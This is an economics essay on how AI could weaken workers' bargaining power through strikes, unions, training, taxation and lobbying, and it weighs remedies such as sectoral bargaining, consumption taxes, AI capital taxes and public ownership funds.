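A strike works because the employer loses sales that it can't make without the strikers. Suppose a firm has sales of 100 a week and pays 60 in wages, for a profit of 40. During a strike it pays no wages but sells nothing, so it makes no profit. If AI and a few managers could keep 40% of sales going at little extra cost, the firm would make about the same profit as before the strike, and only the workers would lose money. Employers could therefore use AI to defeat a strike before the AI was good enough to replace the strikers permanently, because customers may tolerate poor service for a month but not for years.

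Kulveit and colleagues expect unions to lose leverage as employers gain AI alternatives, but their argument is theoretical. Recent disputes suggest that the threat of a strike still works in some skilled occupations. Hollywood screenwriters struck for almost five months in 2023 and won a contract under which studios can't require them to use AI. In November 2026, the 300 American workers at the news agency Reuters, who wanted higher pay and protection from AI, voted on whether to authorise a strike. Turnout was 94%, and 96% of voters said yes (Gruenberg, 2026, *Nationwide, Reuters journalists authorize strike*). Three weeks later, after a year of negotiations, the union had a tentative contract with a 12% raise and "AI guardrails" (Lindsay, 2026, *Reuters Union Averts Strike With Tentative Contract Touting 12% Wage Lift*).

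If the raise covered three years, inflation at the recent rate of 3.7% would offset nearly all of it. The journalists never walked out, so nobody learned how long AI could have kept the news service running.

A contract can protect workers' leverage as well as their jobs if it limits what the employer may do with AI during a dispute. But contracts expire, and the union then has to renegotiate the limits when the software is better. Bivens and Zipperer support such clauses but don't want governments to write them, because lawmakers know too little about individual workplaces. They think the best AI policy is to make unions easier to form, improve social insurance and keep unemployment low.

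### Resisting AI without a union

Workers can also resist on their own, by avoiding AI tools or making them look useless. Lichtenberg (2026) describes two surveys of such resistance in *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI*. In a June 2026 survey of 1,005 employed Americans by the company Software Finder, half said they were actively resisting new AI tools. 45% gave fear of becoming replaceable as a reason, and 13% said they had pretended to use AI while doing the work by hand. In an April survey of 2,400 office workers and executives in the United States and Europe, 29% of employees admitted to sabotaging their employer's AI strategy.

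The sabotage figure warrants caution because it comes from a survey by Writer, which sells AI to businesses, and Workplace Intelligence. The survey also counted using unapproved AI tools and entering company information into public ones as sabotage, so some of the workers it counted may be keen users of AI.

Hidden resistance could keep wages up for a while. If employees conceal how well software does their jobs, the employer will underestimate what it could gain by automating and will bargain less hard. But the employer makes no promise in return, so the protection ends when the employer finds out. Resisters in the Software Finder survey earned about 20% less than people who embraced AI. Lichtenberg thinks this is probably because managers and other high earners are more likely to adopt AI, not because adopting it protects pay.

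### Why unions are slow to rebuild

When a unionised workplace closes, its members disperse, while a new firm usually starts without a union. Suppose unions represent 10% of workers and lose 3% of their members a year through closures. They would have to recruit 0.3% of the workforce each year to keep that share, and about three times as many to double it in twenty years. Union membership fell from 20.1% of American employees in 1983 to 9.9% in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

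Reuters provides some evidence that an existing union can stay strong without striking often. *Reuters journalists authorize strike amid concerns over AI protections and wages* (Culpepper, 2026) reports that an open-ended strike there would have been the first since 1980, although the union staged a 24-hour walkout in 2022. About 270 of the 300 workers were still willing to authorise an open-ended strike. Building a union where none exists is harder, but *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) suggests that the skilled professionals threatened by AI may be better at organising than the workers displaced by earlier machines.

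Low union membership matters less where the law extends union agreements to workers who haven't joined. In France only about a tenth of employees belong to a union, but collective agreements cover nearly all employees because the government applies the agreements to whole industries. A country could therefore restore some bargaining power by changing the law, without waiting for unions to recruit workplace by workplace. Unions would still need enough active members to negotiate a good agreement.

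### When nobody trains for the work

People may stop learning a skill because they expect AI to replace it, even if that expectation is wrong. Kulveit and colleagues call this "anticipatory disinvestment". Suppose training costs four times what it adds to a worker's annual output, so it takes four years to pay for itself. If employers and workers expect AI to take over the job in three years, neither will pay for the training. Skilled workers then become scarce, which gives firms another reason to automate.

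There is little data on how AI affects the training of new workers. The closest evidence is the fall in hiring of young Americans into jobs exposed to AI, since beginners learn much of their trade at work. But this evidence covers hiring, not training, and young people could be learning something more useful elsewhere.

Scarcity can also raise pay, as it did for American teamsters in the early 1900s. If AI is worse than expected, wages in neglected occupations should rise and attract trainees, though a shortage of surgeons would take far longer to fix than a shortage of drivers. The loss becomes hard to reverse if AI is good enough to cover the shortage in the meantime, because pay then never rises enough to make training worthwhile.

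### When income moves out of the tax collector's reach

Governments could compensate workers for lower pay, but much of their revenue comes from taxing pay. In the European Union, governments take about 37% of labour income and 20% of capital income, according to *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026). Each euro of income that moves from workers to owners of capital therefore reduces tax revenue by about 17 cents.

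Bastani and colleagues model what happens if machines take over another 5% of all tasks in private business and 2.5% in public services. Output grows by 12%, wages by 2.8% and income from capital by 23%. Tax revenue also rises, but by less than output. If health care, education and other public services grow by the 11.3% that people would want, the budget deficit increases by 0.87% of the economy's output. If they stay the same size, the deficit shrinks by 1.54% of output. Services could grow by 7.3% without raising the deficit.

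In this scenario, Europeans own the machines. The results change if foreign investors finance all the new capital, as they might if European firms rent their AI from American companies.

| Who owns the new capital | Change in deficit if services grow with demand | Change in deficit if services stay the same size |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | +0.87 | −1.54 |
| Foreigners, taxed where the capital is used | +0.8 | +0.2 |
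| Foreigners, taxed only in their own country | +2.9 | +2.9 |

The figures are percentages of output. In the last row, Europe collects neither capital taxes nor consumption taxes on the new capital income, since the owners spend the money elsewhere. Governments can avoid most of this loss by taxing profits where companies earn them, if they can establish where that is.

These figures are illustrations that hold tax rates fixed, not forecasts, and governments could adjust. If pensions and other cash benefits rose only in line with prices, spending on them would fall by about 2% of output, which would more than cover the 0.87%, but pensioners and the unemployed would fall behind everyone else. Governments could also narrow the gap between the two tax rates. The deficit rises by 1.43% of output in Slovakia, where the gap is widest, but by only 0.41% in Luxembourg, where it is among the narrowest.

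Bastani and colleagues find that tax revenue can grow every year and still fall behind the cost of the services that voters expect. A collapse in American revenue looks unlikely. The think tank ITIF considers fears for the tax base exaggerated, and its *Bad Taxes Would Slow AI Innovation* (2026) describes a model in which labour's share of income would have to drop from 57% to 52% in a single year before tax revenue fell. The official American share has fallen 11 points since 2000, less than half a point a year.

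*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) points out that higher taxes on capital would often require countries to cooperate, because capital moves more easily than people. Some kinds of capital move more easily than others. A company can't move a data centre it has already built, but it can build the next one abroad. It can also assign the profits from its software to a subsidiary in a low-tax country with little more than paperwork.

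### When owners shape the law

People who profit from AI can spend part of their gains on lobbying for laws that protect the rest. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with the tobacco industry, which influenced both governments and public attitudes for decades. The comparison gives some hope, because many governments eventually taxed cigarettes heavily and banned smoking in public places. But people didn't lose political strength while they waited for those laws. If AI steadily weakens workers, a twenty-year delay could also leave them less able to win the laws they need.

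Owners have the most influence when they want the same thing, but their interests often differ. Companies that buy AI want it to be cheap, while developers want to charge more. British landowners and factory owners also had different interests when Parliament limited factory hours.

Owners may find allies among workers. Jedlička imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists" that includes employees of AI companies, their suppliers and anyone else whose living depends on AI spending. He also describes how early decisions become hard to change. In 1846 Parliament settled a dispute between British railway companies over the width of their tracks, and the cost of relaying track helped make such choices permanent. A tax exemption for data centres would be easier to reverse than a railway gauge, but companies that had invested because of the exemption would fight to keep it.

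### Whether people would push back

Kulveit and colleagues expect each of these losses to worsen the others. Companies that grow rich from AI use their money to influence governments, and friendlier laws then make them richer. Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, objected in August 2026 that such scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. In his view, they portray people as onlookers and leave out conflict, organised resistance and differences between countries.

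His historical examples of resistance include the English textile workers who broke machines in 1811–12 and the farm labourers who destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. He also expects the same technology to have different effects in different places. The European Union, for example, has stricter AI laws and stronger worker protection than the United States. People may react before AI can do what they fear. He would call a reaction strong enough to redirect the development of AI a "social singularity".

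He acknowledges that the machine breakers often had little lasting effect and that a failed revolt can strengthen those in power for decades, so his examples don't show that resistance succeeds. He doesn't estimate how likely any outcome is. His summary understates how much attention Kulveit and colleagues pay to remedies. They propose taxes on AI revenue, human oversight and faster democratic procedures, and they believe it is still possible to intervene.

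Their original paper, published in January 2025, already answered this kind of objection by arguing that rivals would overtake any company or country that kept people in charge. The more a restriction costs, the more firms gain by evading it, so they expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps unless many countries adopt them.

A firm that keeps its staff and has to charge 10% more will lose customers to its rivals, unless the law requires them to keep their staff too. Customers then pay more, but no firm loses ground to a domestic rival. Britain's ten-hour law worked this way, because it applied to all the country's textile mills. The argument from competition is therefore strongest for military power and for work that crosses borders easily, such as programming and customer support. Jedlička's case is stronger for hospitals, schools, shops and building sites, where foreign rivals can't readily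 take over the work.

A slow loss may provoke less resistance than Jedlička expects. Mass layoffs are a visible event, and people know which employer to blame. A worker whose pay falls behind by 1% or 2% a year has no single event to react to and may blame inflation instead of an employer. But that worker can still strike, which someone replaced by AI cannot. Jedlička also allows for a long quiet period that ends in sudden unrest, so a lack of protest in the early years would not prove him wrong.

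### Remedies that strengthen workers in the labour market

Sectoral bargaining means unions and employers agree on pay for a whole industry. It improves workers' outside options because someone who quits can expect the same minimum pay at another firm in the industry. It also stops employers from undercutting one another on wages. However, like any union agreement, it can't keep pay above the level at which firms would rather automate. That level was 80 in the earlier example of a firm that could automate a post.

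Income support can also improve the outside option, but only if it goes to the right people. The table adds a government payment of 10 to the earlier example, where the outside option is 30 and the wage is 55, assuming that the worker's alternative is to have no job.

| Who gets the payment of 10 | Wage | Worker's income, including the payment | Loss from leaving the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 55 | 55 | 25 |
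| People without a job | 60 | 60 | 20 |
| Everyone | 55 | 65 | 25 |
| People with a job | 50 | 60 | 30 |

Unemployment benefit raises wages even though employed workers don't receive it, because workers lose less by refusing a low offer. A payment to everyone leaves wages unchanged, since people get it whether or not they take the job. A subsidy for people in work lets the employer cut the wage by half the subsidy and makes the worker more dependent on the job.

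The model leaves out savings, which help people hold out for a better offer, so a universal payment might strengthen workers somewhat in practice. It also leaves out the taxes that pay for the support. A benefit can also be too generous for its purpose. If it raised the worker's outside option to 80, worker and employer would have nothing left to share, and the firm would automate the post.

Governments could also try to preserve demand for workers by influencing which technologies companies develop. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) describes research showing that a tax on robots or computing could encourage companies to build tools that help workers instead of replacing them. If replacing clerks is only slightly more profitable than making them more productive, a small tax is enough to change a company's decision. But this approach stops working once human work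 has lost most of its value, because making people somewhat more productive is then worth very little.

ITIF (2026) objects that shifting taxes from labour to capital could slow innovation and the adoption of AI. American chip companies spend about 17.7% of their revenue on research, and advanced industries rely heavily on their own earnings to fund it. A steering tax is partly meant to slow adoption, but the lost output still matters, and the loss is larger if other countries don't impose the same tax.

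### Remedies that tax or spread the returns

Korinek and Lockwood recommend different taxes at different stages, and would rely mainly on taxing consumption while people still do most of the consuming. A constant 25% tax on everything people buy has the same effect as taking 20% of all wages and 20% of all existing wealth, because $100 then buys only $80 worth of goods. The tax reaches people who live on their investments, but doesn't reduce the reward for saving more. The revenue could pay for an equal transfer to everyone, so that the poor gain overall.

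A consumption tax also works better when capital can move between countries, because people pay it where they shop. But it leaves owners in control of whatever they haven't spent, including the votes attached to their shares. It could therefore protect workers' living standards without doing much to reduce the political influence of the rich.

Korinek and Lockwood would tax capital mainly when it earns more than investors need to justify investing. If a project would go ahead for a 6% return but earns 20%, the government could in principle take most of the other 14 percentage points without discouraging it. But a 20% return may be the reward for a risk that ruined other investors, so it is hard to know how much to take. Separating the excess from the return investors need partly answers ITIF's objection, provided governments can do it accurately.

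Much of the public debate in 2026 concerned a simpler idea, taxing the use of AI. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) summarises Dave Friedman's objections to a tax on tokens, the pieces of text that language models process. AI companies decide how to divide text into tokens, so they could reduce the count without changing anything else. Prices per token have also fallen about 200-fold a year, which would soon make a fixed tax either crushing or trivial. And a tax on domestic providers would favour foreign ones. The International Monetary Fund also preferred broader taxes to one that singles out AI. Korinek and Lockwood accept token taxes for now, but only if consumers pay them and businesses don't, which would make them a kind of sales tax.

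Public ownership would give people a share of the returns. A government could build a fund that holds shares in AI companies, much as Norway's fund invests its oil income. But a fund that buys shares at the market price mostly provides insurance. The price already reflects the growth investors expect, so the fund makes unusual gains only if AI exceeds those expectations, which is also when workers are most likely to need the money. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentions a proposal for taxes that create public ownership in AI firms. If companies paid such a tax in shares, the public would gain even if AI only met investors' expectations.

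Universal capital grants would give shares to individuals instead. The United States already has a small programme of this kind, although it was not created in response to AI. Under a 2025 law, the government puts $1,000 into an investment account for American children born from 2025 through 2028. At a return of 7% a year, the account would hold about $3,400 when the child turned 18. A worker on $80,000 whose pay fell behind by 4.9%, the relative loss in exposed jobs, would lose about $3,900 in a single year. Grants would have to be far larger to make up for a lasting loss of pay.

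### Which remedies can wait

Some remedies need employers to need workers, while others would work even in an economy that ran mostly on AI.

| Remedy | What it changes | If employers hardly needed people |
|---|---|---|
| Union contracts on AI | How easily the employer can replace workers | Unions could not enforce them by striking |
| Sectoral bargaining | Pay at other employers | Firms would automate instead of paying more |
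| Steering technology | Demand for human work | Little demand would be left to preserve |
| Unemployment benefit | The worker's outside option | It would provide income but not raise wages |
| Consumption tax | Government revenue | It would work while people did most of the consuming |
| Public funds and capital grants | Ownership | They would still pay out |
| Tax on AI capital | Government revenue | It would become more important |

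The last row matters most in Korinek and Lockwood's final stage, when AI systems use most of the economy's resources themselves and a tax on human consumption no longer raises enough. They compare taxing AI at this stage to harvesting a forest. In a simple version of their model, the best tax takes about 4% of AI capital each year, the rate at which people discount future benefits, and leaves the rest to grow. For the nearer future, *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) finds that taxing AI becomes worthwhile when office workers start to consider switching to manual jobs, and suggests this could happen soon.

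A remedy may have to become law early even if it would still work later. A tax on AI capital could raise enormous sums in an economy that hardly needed workers, but by then voters might have less influence over the government that would have to pass it. Korinek and Lockwood place public funds and capital grants in the preparatory stage, before AI has displaced much labour. Consumption taxes are a partial exception, because most rich countries already collect them and would only need to raise the rate.

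Kulveit and colleagues warn that redistribution would make people who live on government payments dependent on the state's goodwill. Shares in people's own names would be harder to take away than a yearly payment, although owners would still rely on courts to protect their property. Owners would also need to acquire new assets as the economy changes. England's landed aristocracy was rich when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs. Similarly, a fund that held only today's leading companies might own little of importance in thirty years.

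Workers who can still strike effectively could use that leverage to gain something that outlasts it, such as shares. A 12% raise can disappear at the next negotiation if AI later lets the employer cut wages, but workers who had taken part of the raise in shares would still own them.
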